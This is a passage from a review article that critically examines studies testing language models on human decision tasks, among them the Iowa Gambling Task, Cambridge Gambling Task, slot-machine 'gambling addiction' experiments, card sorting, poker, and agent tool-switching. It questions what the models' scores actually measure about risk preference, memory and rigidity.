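Three of the models preferred deck D, which has rare penalties, and two preferred deck C, which has frequent ones. People chose the two decks about equally often. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were more sensitive than people to how often a deck carries a penalty.

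o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred deck C to deck D even though C penalised them more often, so a simple dislike of frequent penalties can't explain their choices. The size of the penalties may matter more. These two models also had the highest estimates of loss aversion, which would give the rarer but larger penalty in deck D more weight. With the 1994 payoffs in units of $100, DeepSeek-R1's parameters give an average utility of 0.28 for deck C and 0.17 for deck D. GPT-4o's parameters give 0.26 for C and 0.33 for D, which matches its preference for D.

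This explanation is incomplete. Li and colleagues changed the payoffs and estimated loss aversion from the same choices it is supposed to explain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the calculation makes decks C and D nearly equal, yet the model chose D about nine times as often.

The order of the chests might also matter. Li and colleagues rotated the options to offset any preference for a position, but rotation keeps the decks in the same circular order, so C comes before D in three of the four arrangements. A model that tried the chests from left to right and stayed with the first good one would end up on C about 75% of the time, even if it had no preference about penalties. This could explain part of o4-mini's preference, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Shuffling the chests completely would test this.

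An even split between decks C and D does not show that people ignored penalty frequency, because individuals with strong but opposite preferences could produce the same average. Comparing only C with D also leaves out the popularity of deck B, which was the clearest sign of sensitivity to frequency in the earlier studies of healthy players.

### Three models and 1,763 students

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used the clinical version of the game, in which the stakes grow as play goes on. It compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played 48 games with ordinary instructions and 48 with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. The models received the dialogue so far and the result of the previous round, and an error-correction step ensured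 that every answer was valid.

With ordinary instructions, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview repeated the same choices without adapting to the results. Zhang and colleagues judged that the two models had failed to follow the task and excluded these conditions. In the remaining conditions, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview earned significantly more than the students as a whole and did about as well as an "expert" group of the 48 students with the highest winnings.

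Leaving out the failed conditions makes sense when studying how a model learns, because those games contain little learning. But the remaining models will look better as a group than an unselected set would. The exclusion also removes cases where a model keeps repeating a losing choice after bad feedback, which a safety tester might want to detect. The tester would need to find out whether the model had misunderstood the task or understood it and persisted anyway.

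The expert comparison also has a selection problem. The experts were the students in the top 3% by winnings, so the group includes people who were lucky as well as people who chose well. A fairer comparison would use one half of the game to select the experts and the other half to score them.

### Do models or people retain more?

The two studies reached opposite results on whether people or language models retain past outcomes longer. The retention estimates from Li and colleagues imply that after ten rounds an outcome keeps about 3% of its weight for people, 22% for GPT-4o and 80% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues fitted the value plus sequential exploration model and found higher retention in people than in language models. They suggest that people integrate past outcomes better, perhaps with the help of somatic markers. The two retention parameters have different names, but a higher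 value of either means that outcomes keep their weight longer.

The stakes grew in one study but not in the other. Within each study, though, people and models faced the same kind of decks, so the difference in stakes could reverse the result only if people and models responded differently to growing stakes.

The studies also used different models. Both included a DeepSeek model, but R1 produces long reasoning before it answers and V3 normally does not. The prompts may have mattered too, because a numbered list of every result makes old outcomes easy to look up, while a message about the latest result may draw attention to it. Neither study varied these features separately, so they remain possible explanations.

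The equations are a particularly plausible cause. Under the decay rule, if a player keeps choosing a deck with a steady utility of u, the deck's expectancy approaches u / (1 − A), where A is retention. This limit is 3.4 times the utility of one card at the students' average retention and 76 times at Gemini 1.5 Pro's. High retention therefore makes choices more predictable, just as a high consistency parameter does. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average consistency was almost the same as the students' (0.41), even though its choices were far more regular, so much of that regularity appeared as retention in the fitted model.

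The model that Zhang and colleagues used also has separate parameters for curiosity. Without them, a player who regularly checks neglected decks may look forgetful. If people explore more than language models do, the simpler equation could underestimate people's retention. Fitting the same equations to both sets of games would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different equations. Until someone does this, neither result is good evidence that language models remember outcomes better or worse than people do.

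### The same model in different harnesses

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the Iowa Gambling Task to four small models in three harnesses. The Query harness lists every past result in the prompt. ReAct has the model write a short reasoning trace before each choice and keeps these traces in the conversation. Reflexion has the model write down lessons from recent rounds and keeps a short, updated set of them for later choices.

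The table shows the average net scores for cards 1–20 and cards 21–40 in 18 games without any induced emotion.

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +1.4, then +7.8 | −2.2, then +4.1 | −4.6, then +12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.1, then −2.9 | +1.2, then +3.6 | −2.1, then +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.4, then −2.7 | 0.0, then 0.0 | 0.0, then +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.3, then −2.7 | −2.1, then −0.6 | +1.4, then +3.6 |

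Ho and colleagues report that scores improved from block to block in all conditions, and that Reflexion came closest to the 1994 human learning curve. Averages for individual models were less uniform. With Reflexion, all four improved, although the gains for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were small compared with the uncertainty. With Query, only GPT-oss-20b improved, and the other three showed no sign of learning from the full record they were given.

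Over the first 40 cards, Qwen3-4B had a net score of −5.0 with Query and +5.1 with Reflexion. A tester who used the net score to measure recklessness would therefore judge the same model differently depending on the software around it.

Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct scored exactly zero in both blocks of every game, and its average profit was also zero. Taking each of the four decks in turn would produce this result, since 40 cards would include ten from each deck, and the losses from A and B would cancel the gains from C and D. These scores match those of the average random player, but the model was probably following a fixed routine regardless of the results.

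The net score can also be misleading in such short games. Llama-3.1-8B with Query had a score of −4.0 after 40 cards but was about $125 ahead on average. At the decks' average payoffs, a score of −4 would mean a loss of $100. The difference is probably because the model had not yet reached many of the large penalties, so some choices that lowered the score still made money.

### Inducing anger

Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether emotion changes how models play, as mood did in the human experiments. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would make it feel a certain emotion, without naming it. Before the game, they put the scene into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. Human readers identified the intended emotion in 95% of sampled scenes. This confirms that the text expressed the emotion, but not that the model was in a corresponding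 state.

In their detailed analysis, Ho and colleagues compared angry and neutral games for each combination of model and harness on the first block, the second block, the 40-card score and the profit. Two of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The experiment could have detected a shift of one or two cards per block in some combinations, but with Reflexion the shift had to be three or four cards, so a moderate effect in that harness could have gone unnoticed.

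Anger seemed to change how some models explored. With Query, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition than in the neutral one, whereas GPT-oss-20b settled later. With Reflexion, GPT-oss-20b recovered more slowly from a poor first block in the anger condition. Ho and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity to penalties, but the pattern was significant in only one model, and they looked for it after finding no general effect. The neutral games had no imagined scene, so some of these differences might come from reading any unrelated story before the game rather than from anger. A control story without emotion would help separate the two effects.

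### Has the model seen this game before?

All three studies took precautions against task recognition, in which a model relies on its training data about the published game instead of learning from the cards.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What this rules out | What a model could still recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Treasure chests instead of decks, new payoffs, rotated positions | Recalling the letters of the good decks or the exact amounts | The loan, the clinical version's hint, and the pairing of larger wins with larger losses |
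| Zhang and colleagues | Random three-letter labels, balanced across the decks | Choosing C and D from memory | The clinical version's growing payoffs |
| Ho and colleagues | Treasure chests instead of decks, and a changing pair of good letters | Scoring well by always choosing C and D | The loan, the hint, and the wins of $100 and $50 |

Ho and colleagues found that models strongly favour certain letters on their first choice, before they have any evidence. Shuffling the decks also spreads this bias across good and bad decks, but does not remove it from individual games. Even after shuffling, the models tended to choose decks with rare losses.

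However, relabelling the decks cannot hide the payoffs. A model that recognised the game could take one card from each deck, see which two paid $100, and avoid them after that. It would take the other 16 cards of the first block from the good decks and score +16. The neutral averages in Ho and colleagues' experiment ranged from −4.6 to +1.4, so these small models were evidently not using such knowledge. In Li and colleagues' study, all five models chose good decks more often as the game went on, which also suggests learning. But a larger model might recognise the game halfway through, and its score would then rise similarly.

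A stronger control would reverse the usual pattern, so that the decks with the larger wins were also the more profitable ones. A model that learned from results would come to choose those decks, while one that relied on knowledge of the published game would avoid them and score badly. None of the three studies tried this. Researchers could also check whether models mention the original game when explaining their choices, although a model might recognise it without saying so.

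### How human is the play?

A model can score like a person without playing like one. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, compared the choices that models and people made in a ten-card version of the game. They measured features such as how often players stayed with a deck after a win, how often they switched after a loss, and how they spread their choices across the decks. For each feature, they calculated how many standard deviations each model's average was from the average of 97 people, then averaged these distances across the features.

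| Model | Average distance from people |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 1.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.32 |

Centaur's lead is not surprising, because other researchers trained this 70-billion-parameter language model on more than ten million human choices in psychology experiments. The distances measure only how unusual a model's choices were, not how good they were. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format, because Centaur played in text while the other three read screenshots of a web page.

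Ten cards are too few to test whether a player gives up a deck that stops being profitable, which is what the game was designed to measure. On the 1994 schedule, a player would have to take nine of the ten cards from deck B to see its first penalty. Unless the penalties come earlier in this version, it measures only first impressions and habits.

Rmus and colleagues also showed that it is easy to train a model to play like people. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters started at a distance of 0.81 from people, and training that directly rewarded it for matching the measured features reduced the distance to 0.06. When they left some features out of the training, the distance on those features was 0.36, so the model matched the features it was trained on much better than other features of human play.

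Centaur's similarity to people could likewise have several causes. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a control that would help distinguish them. It compares a model's predictions from the full text with its predictions when the instructions are missing or only the past choices remain. If a model predicts people just as well from past choices alone, it is probably relying on habits such as repetition rather than understanding the game.

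*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting human choices in three model families. A chatbot that plays the Iowa Gambling Task differently from people may therefore be showing a general effect of this training rather than a particular attitude to risk.

More memory doesn't necessarily make a model's play more humanlike. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on 25 tasks, including the Iowa Gambling Task. They scored each choice by the probability that a network trained on human games assigned to it. Memory raised these scores, but in the two models whose probabilities they could examine, most of the gain came from more predictable choices. In one of the other tasks, a player who always gave the same answer would have scored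 higher than people did.

### What could these scores measure?

The table rates how well the evidence supports five possible explanations of the models' scores.

| Explanation | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency learning | Strong for the high scores | Good choices became more common as results accumulated, even with new payoffs or shuffled decks. |
| Instruction-following | Strong for some low scores | Two excluded conditions and one apparent fixed routine showed little response to the results. |
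| Reversal learning | Plausible but untested | GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion first favoured the bad decks and then left them, but slow learning could look the same. |
| Task recognition | Possible for the larger models | The safeguards hide labels and amounts, not the basic pattern of payoffs. |
| Risk preference | Weak | The decks differ in expected value, so a model can score well by maximising profit whatever its attitude to risk. |

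Dealing the same cards in a different order, as Fellows and Farah did with patients, would test the reversal explanation.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play 19 variations of the Iowa Gambling Task, ten times each. In some they told the model to play a risk-taking or risk-averse person, and in others they changed the scores, the story or the randomness of its answers. GPT-4o mostly chose the good decks in every variation and preferred D to C. Either the role had little effect on the model, or a risk-taker who has worked out the decks still has no reason to choose the ones that lose money. In both cases, a tester could not tell from the net score how much risk GPT-4o would accept.

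## Language models on betting and rule-change tests

The Iowa Gambling Task mixes learning, risk preference and reversal learning, but other tasks focus on one of them. Some state the odds, so the player has nothing to learn, and others change the rule partway through to see how quickly the player adapts. Even in simpler tasks, a score supports a label such as "risk-taking" or "rigid" only if a player without that trait would have behaved differently.

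### Betting when the odds are known

Li and colleagues gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to the same five models that played their card-deck game and to another 120 people. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin. The player stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points, winning that amount if the guess is right and losing it if not. The split between the colours ranges from 6:4 to 9:1, and the points reset to 100 every eight rounds.

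All five models nearly always chose the more common colour, but they staked very different amounts. People staked about 25% when the split was 6:4 and more as the odds improved. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds, which Li and colleagues call the strongest risk-taking tendency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly less than 30%.

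A player with S points who stakes a fraction b of them on a colour with probability p can expect to gain:

S · b · p − S · b · (1 − p) = S · b · (2p − 1)

With 100 points, the stakes have these expected gains:

| Stake | Split of 6:4 | Split of 9:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1 | +4 |
| 25% | +5 | +20 |
| 50% | +10 | +40 |
| 75% | +15 | +60 |
| 95% | +19 | +76 |

The largest stake, 95%, has the highest expected value at both splits and at every split between them. The instructions were to maximise points, and a player who does that stakes 95% every time, whatever their attitude to risk. Li and colleagues call this the value-maximising strategy, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to its total score.

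The strategy produces a high average but usually a poor result. Suppose each of the eight possible splits, from 1:9 to 9:1, comes up once before the points reset. A player who always stakes 95% would finish with about 2,060 points on average, but with 14 or fewer about 64% of the time, because two wrong guesses leave almost nothing. A player who stakes 25% at 6:4, 50% at 7:3 and 8:2, and 75% at 9:1 would average only about 690 points but would beat the first player in all of those bad runs. People who raise their stakes as the odds improve may therefore care more about the usual result than the average.

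Li and colleagues write that failing to adjust stakes to the odds, as the models did, often accompanies addiction and depression in people. The two models that staked around 90% could equally have been maximising points. GPT-4o's flat, moderate stakes are harder to justify, because even a cautious player should stake more at 9:1 than at 6:4. GPT-4o seems to have largely ignored the odds when choosing its stake, and the pattern held in all 19 variations of the prompt.

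A fitted risk-aversion parameter classed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as strongly risk-seeking, but it would also class a player who simply maximises average points that way. The statistical model used to estimate the parameter applies a logarithm to the player's points, which builds in caution about large losses, and it has no setting for such a player. It can reproduce 95% stakes at 6:4 only by giving losses almost no weight, which counts as risk-seeking.

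Bets that lose money on average would separate the two explanations, since a value-maximiser refuses them and a player who likes risk may accept them. In the Cambridge task, a player who picks the more common colour never faces such a bet. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) offered language models gambles with a negative expected reward, and the models refused nearly all of them. These refusals fit value-maximising better than a liking for risk.

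Poker also mixes risk appetite with skill. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em and measured how often each chose to enter a hand and how often it raised in the first round of betting. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered 18% to 23%. These habits were stable from session to session, and four of the six models did not change significantly when they played against other models. This is good evidence that the models differ consistently.

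The betting results are weaker evidence that GPT-5.4, the most "aggressive" model, likes risk. At the mixed tables it won 31% of all hands, when an equal share would be 17%. A player who enters more hands naturally wins more of them, and winning more hands doesn't necessarily mean winning more chips. But GPT-5.4 also won 58% of the hands it entered, at least as high a share as its more selective opponents. Entering often may simply have been a good strategy against cautious players.

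### Losing money on a slot machine

A test of loss chasing should use a game that the player would do better to quit. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar staked returns 90 cents on average, so a model maximises its expected money by stopping immediately. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

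In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt by adding or leaving out five pieces, such as an instruction to set a target or a statement of the odds. Depending on the model, 0% to 3% of games with fixed bets ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5% to 72% of games in which the model chose the amount.

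Lee and colleagues describe the play with three indicators, each using the ratio r_t, the bet in round t divided by the balance at that point. There are n betting rounds, and L is the set of losing rounds after which the model had another betting decision.

betting aggression = (1/n) · Σ min(r_t, 1)

loss chasing = (1/|L|) · Σ max(0, (r_{t+1} − r_t) / r_t), summed over the rounds in L

extreme betting = (1/n) · Σ 1[r_t ≥ 0.5]

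The first is the average share of the balance that the model bets. The second is the average relative rise in that share after a loss, with any fall counted as zero. The third is the proportion of bets that are at least half the balance.

"Loss chasing" suggests raising bets to win money back, but the indicator can rise even when bets fall. If a player with $100 loses a $50 bet and then bets $30, the ratio of bet to balance rises by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6, although the bet has dropped by 40%. When bets were fixed at $10, the ratio still rose by an average of 10% after a single loss because the balance had shrunk. It rose by 58% when models could choose their bet size, so a shrinking balance with constant bets cannot explain the whole effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and interpret the indicator as exposure to risk after a loss.

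#### Is freedom to choose the cause?

Models that could choose their bets could also bet more than $10, which might explain the bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three of the models the same maximum bet ($10, $30, $50 or $70) under both rules. One rule required the model to bet the maximum every time it played, while the other let it bet any amount up to the maximum. Letting models choose their bets raised the average bankruptcy rate across the three models at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

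The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bet sizes, even though they placed smaller bets. With fixed $70 bets, GPT-4o-mini played in only 36% of games, never bet again after a first loss and never went bankrupt. When it could choose bets of up to $70, it played every game, bet about $21 on average and went bankrupt in 40% of them. It lost more often mainly because it kept playing. Gemini 2.5 Flash played every game under both of these rules, and its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% with fixed bets to 62% with chosen bets.

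These games used prompts with all five extra pieces. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule. Free choice therefore seems to increase bankruptcy when something else in the prompt already encourages play.

A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games with any bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
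|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Chosen every round, up to $100 | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could revise its bet. Letting the model choose its first bet and raising the maximum bet made little difference. The average bet was lower when the model could revise it, so the increase came from playing about 16 rounds of a losing game instead of one or two. "Persistence after losses" describes this behavior more accurately than "recklessness". The model may also have escalated its bets somewhat, since in the main experiment LLaMA-3.1-8B tended to bet a growing share of its balance as a game went on.

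#### Does "addiction" fit?

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that a model experiences craving or withdrawal. They chose their measures to match clinical signs of pathological gambling: losing control of bet size, chasing losses and raising one's own targets. In five of the six models, phrases about recovering losses were more common in the written reasoning under free betting. The researchers found these phrases with a keyword search that they did not check against human judgements.

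The prompt strongly affected the models' behaviour. The gap between free and fixed betting shrank when Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best.

| Model | Bankrupt with free bets, no instruction | Bankrupt with free bets, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 0% |
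| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |

A person with a gambling disorder may know that the odds are bad and still keep playing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-2-9B almost stopped going bankrupt after one explanation. They may have taken the original prompt, in which they were playing a slot machine at a casino, as a request to play. LLaMA-3.1-8B fits the clinical comparison better because it went bankrupt in nearly half its games despite the explanation, although it is also possible that it failed to apply what it had read.

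Stating the odds alone was less effective than explaining what followed from them. Some prompts gave both the 30% chance of winning and the threefold payout, from which a model could work out the 10% average loss. Among prompts with the same number of extra pieces, those with both facts led to bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

### Choosing between equally bad gambles

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to a strict test of risk preference. In each round, the model could leave with its money or invest in one of three gambles. The payoffs below are for the two open-weight models, LLaMA and Gemma.

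| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payout per $1 | Average result per $1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 50% | $1.80 | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| Middle variance | 25% | $3.60 | −$0.10 | $1.56 |
| High variance | 10% | $9.00 | −$0.10 | $2.70 |

All three gambles lose 10 cents per dollar on average, so maximising expected value cannot explain a preference among them. Prompts that asked the model to set its own goal raised the high-variance gamble's share of choices from 26–32% to 38–42% across the six models. They also nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. An instruction to maximise reward had almost no effect on the bankruptcy rate here.

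A goal can make a risky gamble sensible. Suppose a player has $10 and wants $90. One $10 bet on the high-variance gamble has a 10% chance of reaching $90. A player who keeps staking everything on the low-variance gamble needs four wins in a row, and the chance of that is about 6%. The goal prompts may therefore have changed the models' objective more than their preference for risk. This would not explain why the models also raised their targets during play. Based only on goals stated outright, the models raised their targets in 25% to 37% of games with a goal prompt and almost never without one.

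Some of the apparent risk-taking also came from the software that read the answers. Many replies from the two GPT models reached their length limit before stating a decision, and the software then recorded the last option mentioned as the choice. The menu for these models listed the high-variance gamble last. Without a goal prompt, GPT-4o-mini appeared to choose that gamble 45% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 36%. In replies that did state a decision, the two models together chose it about 5% of the time. Goal prompts raised that figure to between 20% and 26%, so they did increase risk-taking, but the original rates are unreliable.

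### Sorting cards when the rule changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each choice is right. Li and colleagues changed the rule without telling the player after every eight correct answers in a row. Over 64 rounds, four of their five models sorted more cards correctly than 120 people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as the people.

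Testers usually look for rigidity in perseverative errors, in which the player keeps following a rule that no longer works. People made fewer of these than other errors, while the four better models made more, which might suggest that the models were better at the task but more rigid.

A perfect player would show the same pattern. Nobody can detect an unannounced change until the old rule fails, so even a perfect player makes one perseverative error after each change. The player then has to guess between the two remaining rules, which adds half a non-perseverative error on average. Perfect play therefore produces about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors. The number of perseverative errors after each change is a better measure of rigidity than their share of all errors.

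Other studies disagree about how well models do. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was much less accurate than people, and perseverative errors did not decline as the model saw more results under the new rule. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Differences in the models, the prompts or what the models had to read could explain the disagreement.

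*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 11 people. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on written descriptions of the cards. Models generally did worse on pictures of the cards, although the rules were the same, so a low score on the picture version partly reflects trouble reading images.

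They also distinguished two kinds of error that could lower the score: choosing a rule that feedback had already eliminated, and making a mistake after at least three correct answers in a row, called failure to maintain set. On pictures, weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. Some of these models went back to a discarded rule, as a rigid player might. Others stopped following a rule that was still working, which is closer to the opposite of rigidity.

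Models in both this study and Li's received a written history of their earlier choices, which complicates the comparison with people. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the history does not undermine the test, because it never includes the current rule. But when they gave the history to people, the average human score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 out of 1. A comparison in which only the models have the history therefore slightly favours them.

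### Reversing a choice

Reversal learning should be tested separately because difficulty with it largely explained the ventromedial patients' low scores on the Iowa Gambling Task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested it in Centaur, the language model that other researchers had trained on human choices. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 choices.

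Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama 3.1-70B, the model it came from, in games that a standard learning model had played. When the two models played games themselves, Centaur reversed its choices only weakly after the rule changed, and Llama did better. In some games Centaur stayed with the first option to the end, and in others it chose each option about half the time, as if at random.

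Like the formal models of human players, a language model can predict a player's choices well just by repeating the previous one. If a player makes 100 choices and switches only once, this method correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first and misses only the switch. Centaur's predictions are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when an option stops paying. On card sorting, which was not part of its training, Centaur made many more perseverative errors than people, and many more mistakes after finding the right rule.

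Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, asked people and models to respond "left" or "right" to four nonsense words. Occasionally, the correct answer reversed for all four without warning. A person or model that understands this can change every answer after one error, while one that has learned four separate associations has to correct them one at a time.

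After that first error, accuracy in some sessions recovered immediately, to more than 90% in people and about 80% in models. Zeng and Wang selected these sessions because accuracy on the next trial was above chance, so the sharp recovery is partly a result of the selection. The proportion of sessions that met this criterion is more informative. It was lower for models than for people, and among the open-weight models it rose with size. This suggests that slow reversal is at least partly a limit on capability, since a small model may keep giving its old answers because it failed to infer the shared rule, rather than because of a disposition against changing them.

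### Tools that silently stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied the same problem using software agents instead of cards. The main test asked an agent to arrange meetings over 90 turns. The agent had three groups of tools for finding a free time. All three appeared to do the same job, but only one worked at any moment. At certain points the working group changed without notice, and calls to the old one began to fail. In a control condition, Ye left the working group unchanged at the later points.

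Set-shifting accuracy, Φ, measures how consistently the agent uses the working group. After each change point k, the target share s_k is the proportion of the agent's calls to the three groups that go to the one that works. The accuracy multiplies these shares:

Φ = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K

An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool on every turn has a target share of one half. Its accuracy is 0.25 after two change points and 0.125 after three, even if it finishes every task. Ye therefore also recorded how often the agent completed the task.

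The table compares four models when the working group stayed the same and when it changed to a group that had never worked before. The last column counts the runs in which the agent had settled on the old group before the change, meaning that it made at least 80% of its calls to that group.

| Model | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, new group | Tasks completed, new group | Had settled on old group |
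|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .28 | .14 | 87% | 2 of 16 runs |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .82 | .38 | 66% | 12 of 16 runs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .64 | .15 | 39% | 10 of 16 runs |
| MiMo v2.5 | .22 | .06 | 60% | 2 of 16 runs |

GPT-5.5's behaviour looks more like hedging than rigidity. Its accuracy was low even when nothing changed, because it usually called tools from several groups. It completed the most tasks after the change, and it used the same combination of groups throughout a period only 9% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the others. Measuring flexibility by accuracy would still make GPT-5.5 look much more rigid than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

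DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer example of rigidity than MiMo v2.5, even though it was more accurate. Its average combines runs in which it used the working group almost exclusively with others in which it hardly used it. In the runs where it had settled on the old group, it went back to that group whenever it later missed the new one. MiMo v2.5 had rarely settled on the old group, so most of its failures cannot come from sticking with it.

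In one DeepSeek run, the agent chose the first group at the start and kept using it after two changes, despite bad feedback. Asked to find a time on Tuesday morning, it tried two broken tools, noted that everything had failed, and drafted a message proposing 1:30 in the afternoon. It never tried another group in the remaining turns. Clearer feedback may not solve this. In a small follow-up, Ye made the failing tools return a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, and accuracy barely changed for either DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.5.

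Instructions had a much larger effect on some models. In an added prompt, Ye told the agent to reuse the tool that had just worked, switch groups after a failure and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from .14 to .86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from .38 to .74. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from the instruction not to mix groups, since its low score had come from mixing them. The prompt specified the behaviour that earns a high score on the index, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had been rigid before.

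Ye's descriptions of the tools also affected whether agents mixed them. In a cloud storage task with five groups of tools, GPT-5.5 used all five groups on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when they presented them as competing providers. Calling several tools can make sense when any of them might fail, though it makes an agent slower and more expensive to run.

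The policy prompt hardly helped the other two models. Accuracy rose from .13 to .15 for MiMo v2.5 and from .25 to .32 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and both still often missed the working group. Because the prompt specified exactly what to do after a failure, their remaining errors may reflect limited ability to follow such a rule over a long session more than a preference for familiar tools.

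## Whether scores agree across tests and predict advice

If a model's bets reflect an appetite for risk, the model should also take relatively large risks on other tests and give people relatively bold advice. Researchers can check this by testing many models and measuring whether their scores correlate across tests and with the boldness of their advice. Correlation across tests would be convergent evidence, and correlation with advice would be evidence of criterion validity, at least for models that people use as advisers.

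### Surveys, lotteries and dilemmas

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) made a broad comparison of this kind in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They gave 54 language models eight risk evaluations, two versions of each type in the table. They also gave four of the eight to 547 people, each of whom completed three.

| Type | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
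| Survey | Rates its own willingness to take risks, or how likely it would be to do things such as skydiving | Average rating |
| Lottery | Advises a user whether to take a gamble or a sure payment | The sure payment at which the model stops recommending the gamble, compared with the gamble's average value |
| Written advice | Answers a person's dilemma, such as whether to retrain for a new career | How risky the answer is compared with other models' answers |
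| Preferred advice | Rates two ready-made answers to such a dilemma | How strongly the model prefers the riskier answer |

Most of the dilemmas came from 254 of the human participants, who each described two risky decisions from their own lives. To score written advice, another language model compared pairs of answers and judged which was riskier. Fish and colleagues converted these judgements into a strength s for each model, using the formula:

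P(model i's answer is riskier than model j's) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Grok 4.20 scored 0.53 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored −0.56, so the judge should rate Grok's answer as riskier about 75% of the time, excluding ties. The same two models wrote the ready-made answers for the preferred-advice measure.

#### Why 25 models dropped out

Fish and colleagues kept 29 of the 54 models for the main analysis. To qualify, a model had to get at least 95% of a set of economic reasoning questions right and respond consistently on every evaluation. For example, its ratings of the same survey question could vary only slightly, and when it answered the same dilemma more than once, the judge had to rate the answers equally risky at least 40% of the time.

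This filter is sensible, because a score that is mostly noise doesn't measure a preference, but it narrows the range of models the results cover. Ten of the remaining models come from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, six from Google and three from xAI. Only two of nine DeepSeek models and one of six Moonshot models qualified. The reasoning questions also included problems about maximising expected utility, so the filter may have favoured models that treat a lottery as a calculation.

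#### What predicted the advice

Among the 29 models, survey scores mostly predicted both the advice models wrote and the advice they preferred, but lottery scores predicted neither. Scores on the 30-question survey that includes a question about skydiving correlated at about .39 with the riskiness of written advice and .53 with a preference for riskier advice.

People showed the same pattern as the models for preferred advice, although the correlation with the survey was only about .13. Neither the survey nor the lotteries predicted how risky people's written advice was, whereas the survey was linked to the advice the models wrote.

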